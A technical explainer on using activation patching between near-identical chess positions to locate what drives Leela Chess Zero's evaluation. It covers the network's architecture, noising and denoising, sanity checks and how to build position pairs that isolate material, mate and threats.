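# Activation patching between near-identical chess positions to locate what drives Leela Chess Zero's evaluation

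## How Leela turns a chess position into an evaluation

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Chess suits the technique well because two positions can differ by a single pawn and still deserve very different evaluations. The network studied here is part of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess.

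*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes traditional engines as pairing a search through possible lines of play with an evaluation function that programmers write by hand. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that replaced the hand-written function with a trained neural network. Each time the engine's search reaches a new position, it runs the network once. The network returns a probability for every legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Those three chances are the evaluation. From here on, "Leela" means the network alone, run once per position with no search.

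Even without the search, Leela plays far better than most amateurs, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller version of Leela and held ratings above 2600. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put the same network that Jenner and colleagues studied on Lichess and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control. To vary the openings, their bot drew its first few moves at random from its own probabilities, which may have lowered its ratings.

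Leela's evaluation was trained only to predict the final result of each game. Nobody gave the network a concept of material or king safety. Anyone who claims that king safety drives the evaluation is putting a human label on whatever training produced, so the label needs a definition first.

### Material, threats and king safety

Each side starts with sixteen pieces of six types and wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot parry. Material is the weighted count of the pieces each side has left. Beginners learn weights of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A threat is an attack that would win a piece if the opponent ignored it. King safety is how well a king's surroundings protect it.

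Players use these words loosely, so researchers have taken exact definitions from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine whose hand-written evaluation is split into named terms. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists 93 values drawn from it, and Sandmann and colleagues reused that list.

- Material adds up a predefined value for each piece, and these values change with the phase of the game.
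- Threats scores attacks on pieces. It counts hanging pieces (ones the opponent can take for nothing), pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable, and x-ray attacks, where a rook bears on a piece through another piece standing in between.
- King safety depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, on the strength of its shelter and the number of pawns near it, with a penalty if the king stands on a side of the board that has no pawns.

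Stockfish computes a middlegame value and an endgame value for each term, then blends them according to the game phase. It gives threats and king safety both for each player and as a difference between the players, but gives material only as a difference. Sandmann and colleagues report their results in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with the sign adjusted so that positive numbers favour the player to move.

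Stockfish's evaluation terms do not always group features as a player would expect. A discovered attack on the queen counts under a separate term for queens. A pawn in front of a castled king counts towards material, king safety and pawn structure, so removing it changes all three terms. The terms also differ in size, and material dominates the total.

The hand-written evaluation terms come from Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Stockfish made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020 and removed the hand-written one in 2023, so current versions no longer have these terms. Sandmann and colleagues treat the terms as readable functions of a position and do not rely on Stockfish 8 being right about who stands better. They also concede that Leela probably represents things that don't match any of the terms cleanly.

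### The input

Patching research on Leela began with T82-768x15x24h, the strongest officially supported network when Jenner and colleagues started their project. It is a transformer, like today's language models, but each of its tokens represents one of the board's 64 squares instead of a piece of text.

Leela's input represents the position as 12 maps, one for each of the six piece types on each side. Each map is an 8 × 8 grid with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. A few more channels encode castling rights (whether the king and rook may still make their special joint move) and similar facts. The maps are divided between the player to move and the opponent rather than White and Black, and the software turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. In the evaluation, "win" likewise means a win for the player to move.

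Every square also gets a fixed list of 64 numbers recording which squares some piece could reach from it in one move. A learned map then turns each square's inputs into a vector of 768 numbers. No information passes between squares at this stage, which makes near-identical positions easier to compare. If two positions differ by one pawn on h6, the two runs enter the first layer with different numbers on h6 and the same numbers on the other 63 squares. However, the castling channels hold the same value on all 64 squares, so a change that also removes a castling right alters every square's input.

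The released network also takes in the game's seven preceding positions, for a full input of 112 maps. This complicates patching, because a position that an experimenter has edited has no game history. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, copies of the current board, and invented earlier positions. The output usually hardly changed, but sometimes it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with or without a history, and found that it played as well as before. Cruz (2025) also used this fine-tuned version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network for most of their work.

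### The body

The 64 vectors then pass through the body of the network, which has 15 layers numbered 0 to 14. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, called its residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. The activations at any point in the network are the numbers there during one run.

A layer has two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between squares and is the only step where a square receives anything from another. Leela has 24 attention heads in each layer, 360 altogether, and L12H12 is shorthand for head 12 of layer 12. For every pair of squares a head computes a score, here for square $i$ receiving from square $j$:

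$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{32}} + b_{ij}$$

The head computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each with 32 numbers, from the residual streams of the two squares. A softmax turns the scores for square $i$ into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to mix information from the whole board into that square. The second step, a feed-forward network, works on each square separately. It is small by the standards of language models, and Jenner and colleagues call Leela "unusually heavy on attention heads".

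The extra term $b_{ij}$, called smolgen, is specific to Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that distance in chess has little to do with geometry, since a bishop can connect opposite corners in one move, and that it also depends on the position, since locked pawns cut off squares that an open board would connect. The module therefore compresses the whole board into a short vector (32 numbers per square, joined and reduced to 256 in the sizes the post quotes) and uses it to generate one additional score for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares in each head. The team estimates that a network with smolgen plays as well as one 50% larger without it, but runs 10% slower.

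Smolgen complicates comparisons between near-identical positions. Because it takes in all 64 squares, an extra pawn on a7 can change how strongly g1 attends to h2 in the first layer, even though neither g1 nor h2 has changed. Jenner and colleagues say that smolgen would make it much harder to explain where an attention pattern comes from, so they take the combined pattern as given.

Normalisation is the other peculiarity. To normalise a vector, the network subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Most modern transformers normalise only the copy of the stream that a layer reads. Leela normalises the stream itself, twice per layer:

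$$h' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h + \mathrm{Att}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h' + \mathrm{FF}(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the stream before the layer, Att and FF are the outputs of the two steps, LN is the normalisation, and $\alpha = (2 \cdot 15)^{1/4} \approx 2.34$ is a constant that keeps training stable. In the common design, the final stream is the sum of what each layer contributed, so one can inspect each contribution separately. Leela rescales the existing stream thirty times, so the size of a contribution at layer 5 is a poor guide to its weight at the end. The dependable way to find that weight is to change something and run the remaining layers again, as patching does. Jenner and colleagues report that the normalisation was no obstacle to their experiments.

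The later networks BT3 and BT4, from the same family, are stronger than T82. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that, when choosing moves without search, BT3 is 179 Elo rating points stronger than the project's best network of the older convolutional type, and BT4 is 270 points stronger. BT4 keeps the 15 layers but widens the stream to 1,024 numbers and has 32 heads per layer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) credits the transformer design with adding more than 100 Elo points to the full engine's playing strength, and with tournament wins over Stockfish. Patching results from T82 may not hold in these successors.

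### Two heads on one body

After the last layer, separate small modules called heads, which are unrelated to attention heads, turn the 64 vectors into outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head gives the evaluation. A third head, which the rest of this report does not use, estimates how long the game will last.

The policy head computes two new vectors for each square, one for its role as the source of a move and one for its role as the target. A move's score is the dot product of the source vector of the square the piece leaves and the target vector of the square it lands on. The head discards illegal moves, and a softmax converts the remaining scores to probabilities. Pawn promotions involve some extra computation, but the score of a rook move from d4 to h4 depends only on the body's output for those two squares.

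The value head uses the whole board. It applies one learned map to every square and cuts the 768 numbers down to 32. It joins the 64 results, in fixed order, into a single vector of 64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, reduces these to 128, and from the 128 produces three scores. A softmax makes them the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss:

$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{win}}}}{e^{z_{\text{win}}} + e^{z_{\text{draw}}} + e^{z_{\text{loss}}}}$$

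Invented scores of 1, 0 and −1, for instance, give about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Someone asking why Leela prefers a move knows which two squares to examine at the end of the body, but for the evaluation, all 64 squares feed the value head. Because their order is fixed, the head can weigh the same 32 numbers differently on g1 and on a5. Not every network allows this. The models that Monroe and colleagues train average the 64 squares before computing the value, so that computation cannot treat g1 and a5 differently.

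Some evidence from BT4 fits this contrast. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer with a large set of sparsely active features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. The features that matter for the top move concentrate on its source and target squares as depth increases, and by the last layer almost all of their effect comes from those squares. Two last-layer features instead spread over the entire board, one when the predicted value is above 0.8 and the other when it is below −0.8. When the high-value feature is active, the value exceeds 0.8 about 90% of the time, but the feature is active in only 42% of the cases where the value is that high. These percentages measure only agreement, so they don't show whether the value head uses either feature.

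### Readable and used

The same gap exists for any concept that researchers find by reading a network's activations. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the activations, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero with the Stockfish terms. If the probe predicts well, the concept is readable from those activations.

A linear probe's success may mean little. With fixed piece values, for example, material is a weighted count of the marks in the 12 input maps, so a linear probe could read it perfectly from the raw input, before Leela has computed anything. Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights is a partial safeguard. Jenner and colleagues did this with a probe that predicts the target square of the third move in the best line, which is the first player's second turn. The probe was 92% accurate on the real network and 15% accurate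 on the random one, so the information came from something Leela had learned. This comparison doesn't show whether an output depends on that information.

The value head's first linear map takes 768 numbers to 32, so it sends at least 736 independent directions to zero. A concept that lay wholly along those directions after the last layer could still be read from the vectors but would not affect the evaluation. It might instead serve the policy head, which applies different weights to the same vectors.

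Sandmann and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They skipped Leela's later layers and passed the intermediate activations straight to the policy head to see which move Leela would have picked at each depth. In 8,648 tactical puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Probes could still read the third move of the winning line in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy. Yet the value head gave the positions an average win probability of 21.6%, below the 36.3% it gave to a loss, whereas puzzles that Leela solves averaged a 63.0% win probability. Interfering with the information about the winning line made the winning move even less probable, which shows, as probe accuracy alone could not, that the information had some effect but other considerations outweighed it.

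A probe might find king safety at every layer of Leela even if the win probability did not depend on it. To test whether the value output uses the information the probe reads, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss change.

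## What a patch between two positions does and proves

Patching starts from a pair of chess positions, an original that researchers call the clean position and a slightly changed version that they call the corrupted position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* contains a pair that differs by one pawn. In the original, Black is to move and can trap White's rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, because White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. CF-240M, a larger relative of Leela that Monroe and Chalmers trained, gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning, 54.1% of drawing and 5.6% of losing. Without the b2 pawn, the trap no longer works, and Black's chances become 17.1%, 77.7% and 5.2%, even though White is now a pawn down.

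So CF-240M's evaluation depends on that pawn, but the comparison doesn't show where in the network the dependence lies. Monroe and Chalmers compared only the outputs. To patch this pair at one square and one layer, an experimenter would:

1. Run the network on the clean position and record the evaluation.
2. Run it on the corrupted position, record the evaluation, and store the activations.
3. Run the clean position again as far as the chosen layer, then overwrite the vector on the chosen square with the one stored from the corrupted run. The other 63 squares keep their clean vectors.
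4. Run the remaining layers and the value head on this mixed state.
5. Compare the new evaluation with the two recorded ones.

The site is the place where the replacement happens. Covering every square at each of Leela's 15 layers means repeating steps 3 to 5 at 15 × 64 = 960 sites for each pair. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same procedure for language models, with pairs such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and notes that the patched output typically falls between the two unpatched outputs.

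### The normalised effect

Let $x$ be the clean position and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, and let $h^{\ell}_s(x)$ be the vector on square $s$ as it enters layer $\ell$ in the run on $x$. Thus $h^0$ comes straight from the input step and $h^{15}$ is the body's final output. The evaluation has to become a single number $f$. For the value head, Jenner and colleagues used the win log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the win probability divided by one minus the win probability. Other measures can rank the same sites differently. The normalised effect of a patch is then

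$$E_{\ell,s} = \frac{f(x) - f\big(x;\; h^{\ell}_s \leftarrow h^{\ell}_s(\tilde{x})\big)}{f(x) - f(\tilde{x})}$$

The arrow marks the replacement. An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the clean evaluation, and an effect of 1 means that it changed it fully to the corrupted evaluation. In the rook example, the win log odds are −0.39 with the b2 pawn and −1.58 without it, a gap of 1.19. If a hypothetical patch lowered the win probability to 27%, the log odds would be −0.99 and the effect about 0.5.

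The effect can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. White's loss of the b2 pawn plausibly both hurts and helps Black, who loses the trap but gains a pawn in material. A site that carried only the material count would then have a negative effect, because patching it would give the rest of the network the information that White is a pawn down, which would raise Black's win probability.

Opposite changes can also leave the gap between the two evaluations close to zero, and dividing by such a small gap inflates the effect. In an invented pair with win probabilities of 50% and 49%, the gap is 0.04 in log odds. A patch that lowers the win probability from 50% to 45% has an effect of 5, and one that raises it to 55% has an effect of −5, although each changes it by only five percentage points. One such pair can distort an average. If 99 pairs have an effect of 0.1, adding one with an effect of 5 raises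 the average to about 0.15.

An experimenter can keep small gaps from distorting normalised results by setting a minimum gap before patching, or by dividing the average change by the average gap, so that pairs with small gaps count for little. Jenner and colleagues avoided the division by reporting the raw change in log odds. Their selection rules guarantee a gap of at least 2.2 in log odds for the policy head, because Leela must give the best move at least 50% in the clean position and less than 10% in the corrupted one. The rules set no minimum for the gap in win log odds, so anyone normalising value results on the same pairs would have to check that gap separately.

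### Patches with a known answer

The effects of some patches follow from the architecture alone. These patches are useful for checking code and for identifying results that provide no information about chess.

Consider the vectors entering layer 0. Leela's input step keeps the squares separate, so if the corrupted position lacks one pawn and has the same castling rights, the two runs differ only on that pawn's square. Replacing the vector on that square makes the entire state equal to the corrupted one, and everything after it must come out the same:

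$$h^{0}_s(x) = h^{0}_s(\tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every unchanged square } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E_{0,\,\text{changed}} = 1$$

Patching any of the other 63 squares has no effect, because the patch replaces the square's numbers with identical ones. If the edit moves a piece instead, two squares differ, and the experimenter has to patch both to get the full effect.

At the start of the network, a map of patching effects will always show a large effect at the changed square and none elsewhere, because that square is the only difference between the two inputs. Jenner and colleagues explain the effects in their early layers the same way. A large effect this early is not evidence that Leela computes a threat, or anything else, on that square.

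The guarantee fails if an experimenter uses the original network, which also takes the game history as input, and fills in that history differently for the two runs. Many more squares then differ at the start.

If the experimenter replaces the vectors on all 64 squares at any layer with those from the corrupted run, the patched run must reproduce the corrupted evaluation, up to rounding error. This is because the later layers and the value head take only these vectors as input, including for smolgen's whole-board scores. The effect is therefore 1 at every layer.

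This full swap is a good test of the code. Leela normalises its residual stream twice in each layer, so it is easy to store a vector before a normalisation and write it back after one by mistake. The full swap would expose that error but not mislabelled squares, because swapping all 64 gives the right answer whatever their labels. Squares are easy to mislabel when Black is to move, since the software then turns the board. Patching only the changed square before layer 0 catches a wrong label, because the effect is then 0 instead of 1.

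The newer networks BT3 and BT4 pass only one of these tests. The Leela Chess Zero team reports that the first attention layer seemed to be doing little, so they changed the input step. The new version joins the piece maps of the whole board into one list of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, computes some extra channels from it for every square, and adds them to that square's own input. Removing one pawn can now change all 64 vectors before any attention is applied. A patch on the pawn's square at that point no longer has to reproduce the corrupted evaluation, though the full swap still does. CF-240M embeds each square separately, so both guarantees hold for it. An unfamiliar network can be checked by running both positions and counting the squares on which $h^0$ differs.

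From the first attention layer onwards, information about the changed square can reach any other square, so the results of patching are no longer known in advance. The effects of patching each of the 64 squares separately need not add up to 1, because later layers can combine the squares' activations in highly nonlinear ways.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above copies from the corrupted run into the clean run, which researchers call noising. An experimenter can also copy from the clean run into the corrupted run, and this is denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the clean activations were necessary to maintain the output, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it. For denoising, the natural measure is the share of the gap that the patch recovers:

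$$R = \frac{f(\text{patched}) - f(\tilde{x})}{f(x) - f(\tilde{x})}$$

The two tests can give opposite results for the same square. Suppose two squares carry the same fact, with the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching either square, in either direction, leaves one square at 1 and the other at 0. The effect on the output depends on how the network combines the two values.

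| Output | Clean | Corrupted | One square patched | Noising effect $E$ | Denoising recovery $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the output takes the maximum of the two squares, one intact copy is enough. Noising one square does nothing, so a researcher who only noised would conclude that neither square matters, but denoising either one restores the whole output. If the output takes the minimum, it needs both copies, so noising one destroys it and denoising one restores nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR gates and AND gates. They expect OR-like behaviour from parallel components that can substitute for each other, and AND-like behaviour where a later component depends on an earlier one. If the output averages the squares, noising and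 denoising agree, so a large disagreement between them suggests that the network combines the squares in some other way.

Heimersheim and Nanda discuss language models with backup heads, attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. In one case the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was. If Leela has similar backups for judging a weak king, noising one site at a time will underestimate each site's importance.

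Denoising is misleading in a different way, because it can miss the earlier steps of a computation. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a small language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Likewise, patching a late site in Leela can restore the evaluation of the trapped rook even if an earlier part of the network detected that the rook was trapped.

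For whole squares at a single layer, there is an exact link between the two directions. Suppose an experimenter starts with the corrupted run and restores a set of squares $S$. The resulting state has clean vectors on $S$ and corrupted vectors elsewhere. Starting with the clean run and noising every square outside $S$ produces the same state, so the evaluation must be the same too:

$$R(S) + E(\text{all squares outside } S) = 1$$

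A claim that three squares are sufficient is therefore also a claim that noising the other 61 preserves the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with single patches, then confirming the resulting hypothesis by patching everything outside the proposed set at once and checking whether the behaviour persists. The two claims aren't equivalent for patches on attention heads, because the rest of the residual stream keeps its values from whichever run the experimenter started with.

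Researchers used these ideas in other fields before anyone applied them to chess, and the names still vary. Jenner and colleagues list three closely related methods. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, in which the run that receives the activations is called the "base". Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model recalls facts. They corrupted the clean input with random noise and then restored clean activations, so causal tracing is a form of denoising. Its results depend heavily on the amount of noise, because the model can still give the right answer when there is slightly less. Chess positions are easy to edit by hand, so patching Leela doesn't need random noise. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post explaining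 Jenner and colleagues' methods, calls noising an indirect intervention and denoising a direct one.

### Choosing the site

A patch on one square of the stream replaces all 768 numbers there, including any information that earlier layers brought in from the rest of the board. It is therefore a sensible place to start, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise using such coarse patches before finer ones. But the result only identifies a location. If patching g8 changes the evaluation, the cause could be the king's shelter, a threat to the king, or just the presence of a piece.

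Patching several squares together helps when they hold copies of the same fact, as in the maximum example. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the experimenter needs a reason to choose a set such as the squares around the king or every square on the rook's path.

Patching an attention head's output directly changes only what that head contributes in that layer, usually on all 64 squares at once. It also slightly rescales everything else on those squares, because Leela normalises the sum of the old stream and the new contributions. Leela has 360 heads, so a full sweep takes 360 patched runs per pair of positions. A large effect shows that the head moved information that differs between the two positions, but not which squares the information came from or went to.

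The smallest of these sites is a single attention entry, a number that sets how strongly one square receives information from another in one head. Leela has 360 heads with 4,096 entries each, or 1,474,560 entries in total, which is too many to test one by one on thousands of pairs. Jenner and colleagues first patched head outputs to find a head worth examining, L12H12, and then looked at particular entries inside it.

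They ablated those entries by setting them to zero instead of patching them, and Sandmann and colleagues did the same. Zeroing an entry stops everything the head would have moved along that route, including information that is the same in both positions. Copying the entry from the corrupted run would change only the strength of the connection, and the information moved along it would still come from the clean run. Because the two methods test different things, their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because it isolates a chosen difference and tends to leave the network in a less unusual state than zeroing does.

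Path patching lets a change at one site reach only one chosen later component, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Suppose a head A changes the evaluation, and a later head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B strengthens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish these two cases, which look identical under ordinary patching.

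Single-square patches are hardest to use for the evaluation at the end of the body. Patching one of the two squares that determine a rook move's score replaces half of what that score depends on, but patching one square at $h^{15}$ changes only 32 of the value head's 2,048 inputs, or 1.6%. If the difference between the two rook positions were spread evenly over the board and the squares' contributions simply added up, each square would account for 1/64 of the gap of 1.19, or about 0.019 in log odds, enough to move Black's win probability from 40.3% to 39.9%. A map of single-square effects would then look almost blank, even though the full swap would show that the 64 squares together carry the entire difference.

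Lin and colleagues found whole-board features in BT4's last layer, so this is a practical concern. Patching rows, quarters of the board or random halves would pick up information that is spread out in this way. The models of Monroe and colleagues average the squares, so a last-layer map for them would show only how much each square's vector differs between the two runs, not the role of the square's location on the board.

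### Only the difference shows up

Wherever a patch is applied, it can detect only what differs between the two positions. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two sentences, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

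If both positions in a pair have the same queens, a site that encodes the queens may hold nearly the same numbers in both runs, and patching it will then have almost no effect. Leela's evaluation could still depend heavily on that site. A pair that differs by one queen would reveal this. An effect near zero therefore means only that the site didn't encode the difference between these two positions, or that another site compensated for the patch.

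A large effect is hard to interpret because the copied vector carries everything the edit changed, including changes the experimenter didn't intend. If removing a pawn both exposes the king and changes the material count, a patch that reproduces the drop in win probability could be carrying information about either one.

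## How to build a pair of positions that isolates one difference

Patching detects only what differs between the two positions, so the edit determines what an experiment can find. Experiments with two edits to the same position can therefore identify different parts of the network without contradicting each other. In language models, too, corrupting a different word of a sentence has shifted the effect to other components.

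Editing a chess position seldom changes only one concept, because every piece also controls squares and blocks lines. An experimenter can work out what else each edit changes, then build further pairs with different side effects.

### What the two positions must share

Both positions need the same player to move. Leela's software flips the board when Black is to move, so if the player to move differed, a patch would copy a square's vector to the opposite end of the board. The evaluation would also switch from White's chances to Black's.

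Castling rights have to match too, because they enter the input on all 64 squares. The source code of lczerolens, a library for studying Leela's networks, shows that the standard input also has other maps that cover the whole board. One is filled with ones if Black is to move. Another holds the halfmove clock, which counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw after enough moves without either.

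Mismatches are easy to create by accident. Deleting a rook from its starting corner removes a castling right. An experimenter might also take the clean position from a game with the clock at 12, then type in the corrupted position with the clock at 0. The simplest precaution is to choose positions in which nobody can castle, set both clocks to 0, and compare the two inputs number by number before patching.

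The corrupted position should also resemble chess that Leela has seen. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that in handicap games, where Leela starts without some of its pieces, the regular networks played much worse as more pieces were missing. Missing bishops caused the most trouble, because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. This was the developers' impression of the full engine's play, and they did not examine activations. If it is right, the activations from a board with a deleted bishop may not clearly record that the bishop is gone.

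Removing a piece has side effects, and the developers chose their handicaps to limit them. They remove no pawns, because that alters the pawn structure and can help Leela develop its pieces faster. If they remove one rook, they take the queenside one to keep the right to castle kingside. They remove both bishops or neither, because a single missing bishop leaves the pawn structure unbalanced between light and dark squares long after the opening. These problems are smaller in endgames, where few pieces remain and no particular piece is expected to be on the board, so the examples below are endgames.

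### Material: removing a knight

Chess software writes positions in a notation called FEN, which lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. In all the examples White is to move and neither side can castle.

- With the knight: `6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/2N5/5PPP/6K1`
- Without it: `6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/6K1`

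Each side has a king and three pawns, and White also has a knight on c3. White is three points ahead and should win. Removing the knight makes the position symmetrical, and the game should then be a draw.

This edit changes only one square and barely affects the other two concepts. From c3 the knight attacks a2, a4, b1, b5, d1, d5, e2 and e4, all empty, so removing the knight cancels no immediate threat. None of those squares is near the black king, and both kings keep their pawns.

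Removing the knight still has side effects. White's legal moves fall from 16 to 8, and White loses the knight's later threats, such as a check from e7 after two knight moves. The position also becomes a pawn endgame, because only kings and pawns are left. A site that responds to this pair might therefore encode the material count, the number of legal moves, or the type of endgame.

More pairs can help separate these explanations, but substitutes for the knight need checking on a board. A bishop is worth about the same, but on c3 it would attack the pawn on g7, next to the black king, so removing it would also affect king safety. A pawn on c3 would be a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn could block or capture on its way to promotion, so it would be worth much more than one point in this endgame. It is safer to remove the knight from another quiet square, such as b1. If the same sites matter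 wherever the knight stood, its location becomes a less likely explanation.

### A mate and two ways to prevent it

In `6k1/5ppp/8/r7/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1`, each side has a king, a rook and three pawns. White's rook is on d1 and Black's is on a5. White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8. The rook covers f8 and h8, Black's own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7, and the black rook can neither capture on d8 nor block on e8 or f8.

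Several small edits remove the mate:

| Edit | Squares changed | Material | Black's answer to Rd8 | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn from h7 to h6 | h7, h6 | Equal | The king escapes to h7 | The king's shelter; the pawn covers g5 instead of g6 |
| Rook from a5 to a8 | a5, a8 | Equal | The rook captures on d8 | The black rook leaves the fifth rank and guards the eighth |
| Remove the h7 pawn | h7 | White is a pawn ahead | The king escapes to h7 | The king's shelter and Black's pawn structure |

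Moving the pawn to h6 keeps material equal and removes the mate, but it also changes the king's shelter. If a patch from that position lowers White's win probability, the patch may have carried either the information that the king has an escape square or the conclusion that there is no mate. Moving the black rook to a8 removes the mate without changing the king's shelter, but it also changes what the rook does elsewhere.

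A site that responds to both edits may represent the mate itself, while one that responds only to the pawn edit more likely represents the shelter. This comparison is a proposal, and the judgments about who stands better come from chess analysis, not from running Leela. An experimenter would first have to confirm that Leela's win probability falls after each edit, because if Leela does not detect the mate, there is no difference to locate.

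Removing the h7 pawn changes only one square, but it also changes the material balance. White loses the mate and gains a pawn in material, so the patch combines two effects with opposite signs. Keeping material equal across the pair usually means moving a piece, which changes two squares.

None of these edits tests a threat in Stockfish's sense. White's rook on d1 attacks no black piece, and the mate wins the game, not a piece. A pair for ordinary threats could have a white bishop on d3 and a black knight that moves one square sideways:

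- Knight on a6, where the bishop can take it for nothing: `6k1/5ppp/n7/8/8/3B4/5PPP/6K1`
- Knight on b6, where nothing attacks it: `6k1/5ppp/1n6/8/8/3B4/5PPP/6K1`

Both positions have the same material and king shelter, but the knight's mobility differs. It reaches four squares from a6 and six from b6.

### Generating pairs automatically

Nobody can build thousands of pairs by hand. Jenner and colleagues needed one for each of about 22,500 puzzles, which they had selected from 900,000 on Lichess. They kept puzzles that Leela solves and that a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, does not. Little Demon 2 has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. For each puzzle, their program then searched for a corrupted position:

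1. It generates candidates by making a single edit. The edit adds a pawn of either colour on an empty square, removes any pawn, or moves any piece other than a pawn to an empty square.
2. It discards illegal positions, for example those in which the player who is not to move is in check.
3. It keeps a candidate only if Leela now gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
4. It discards the candidate if Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
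5. It discards the candidate if Leela's expected score, the win probability minus the loss probability, rises by more than 0.1.
6. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

A typical position yields a few hundred candidates. The rook endgame above yields 304 before the legality check: 82 that add a pawn (41 empty squares from the second rank to the seventh, times two colours), 6 that remove a pawn, and 216 that move a king or rook (four pieces times 54 empty squares).

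The 10% filter ensures that the edit spoils the original best move. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect patching to have an effect. The filter on Little Demon 2 removes edits that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land. This filter is strict, since a move that Little Demon 2 gave 10% before the edit must still get at least 8.3% afterwards. The filter on the expected score removes edits that make the original move worse only by making another move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where the player can capture it.

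For the final choice, the program uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $P$ and $Q$ as Little Demon 2's move probabilities in the clean and corrupted positions, and $M$ as their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m P_m \ln\frac{P_m}{M_m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m Q_m \ln\frac{Q_m}{M_m}$$

The sums run over the moves $m$. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no moves in common. Jenner and colleagues chose all the thresholds by looking at examples and call the exact values somewhat arbitrary. They did not adjust the thresholds after seeing patching results, so they did not pick values that favoured their conclusions.

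The method suits their question, which was whether Leela looks ahead. They wanted differences that Leela notices and a network relying on simple patterns misses. The same preference makes the pairs a biased sample for anyone studying the evaluation:

- They come from tactical puzzles and favour differences that are hard to see. If an edit makes the best move worse for a reason that even Little Demon 2 recognises, the program discards it.
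- The program never adds or removes anything larger than a pawn, so the knight pair could not arise.
- An edit may lower the expected score by any amount but may raise it by at most 0.1. Clear improvements for the player to move are missing.

Adding or removing a pawn also changes the material count, and the filters on Little Demon 2 use only its move probabilities. A pair would pass if the pawn changed Little Demon 2's evaluation but not its choice of move. A value patch on such a pair could reflect the hidden tactic, the pawn, or both.

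The program could try two of the edits to the rook endgame, moving the rook to a8 and removing the h7 pawn, but it could not put the pawn on h6 because it never moves pawns. The rook edit would be kept only if Little Demon 2 did not account for the rook's capture from a8 to d8. Moving a king or rook can also remove a castling right, so anyone reusing the method should compare the castling channels for each pair.

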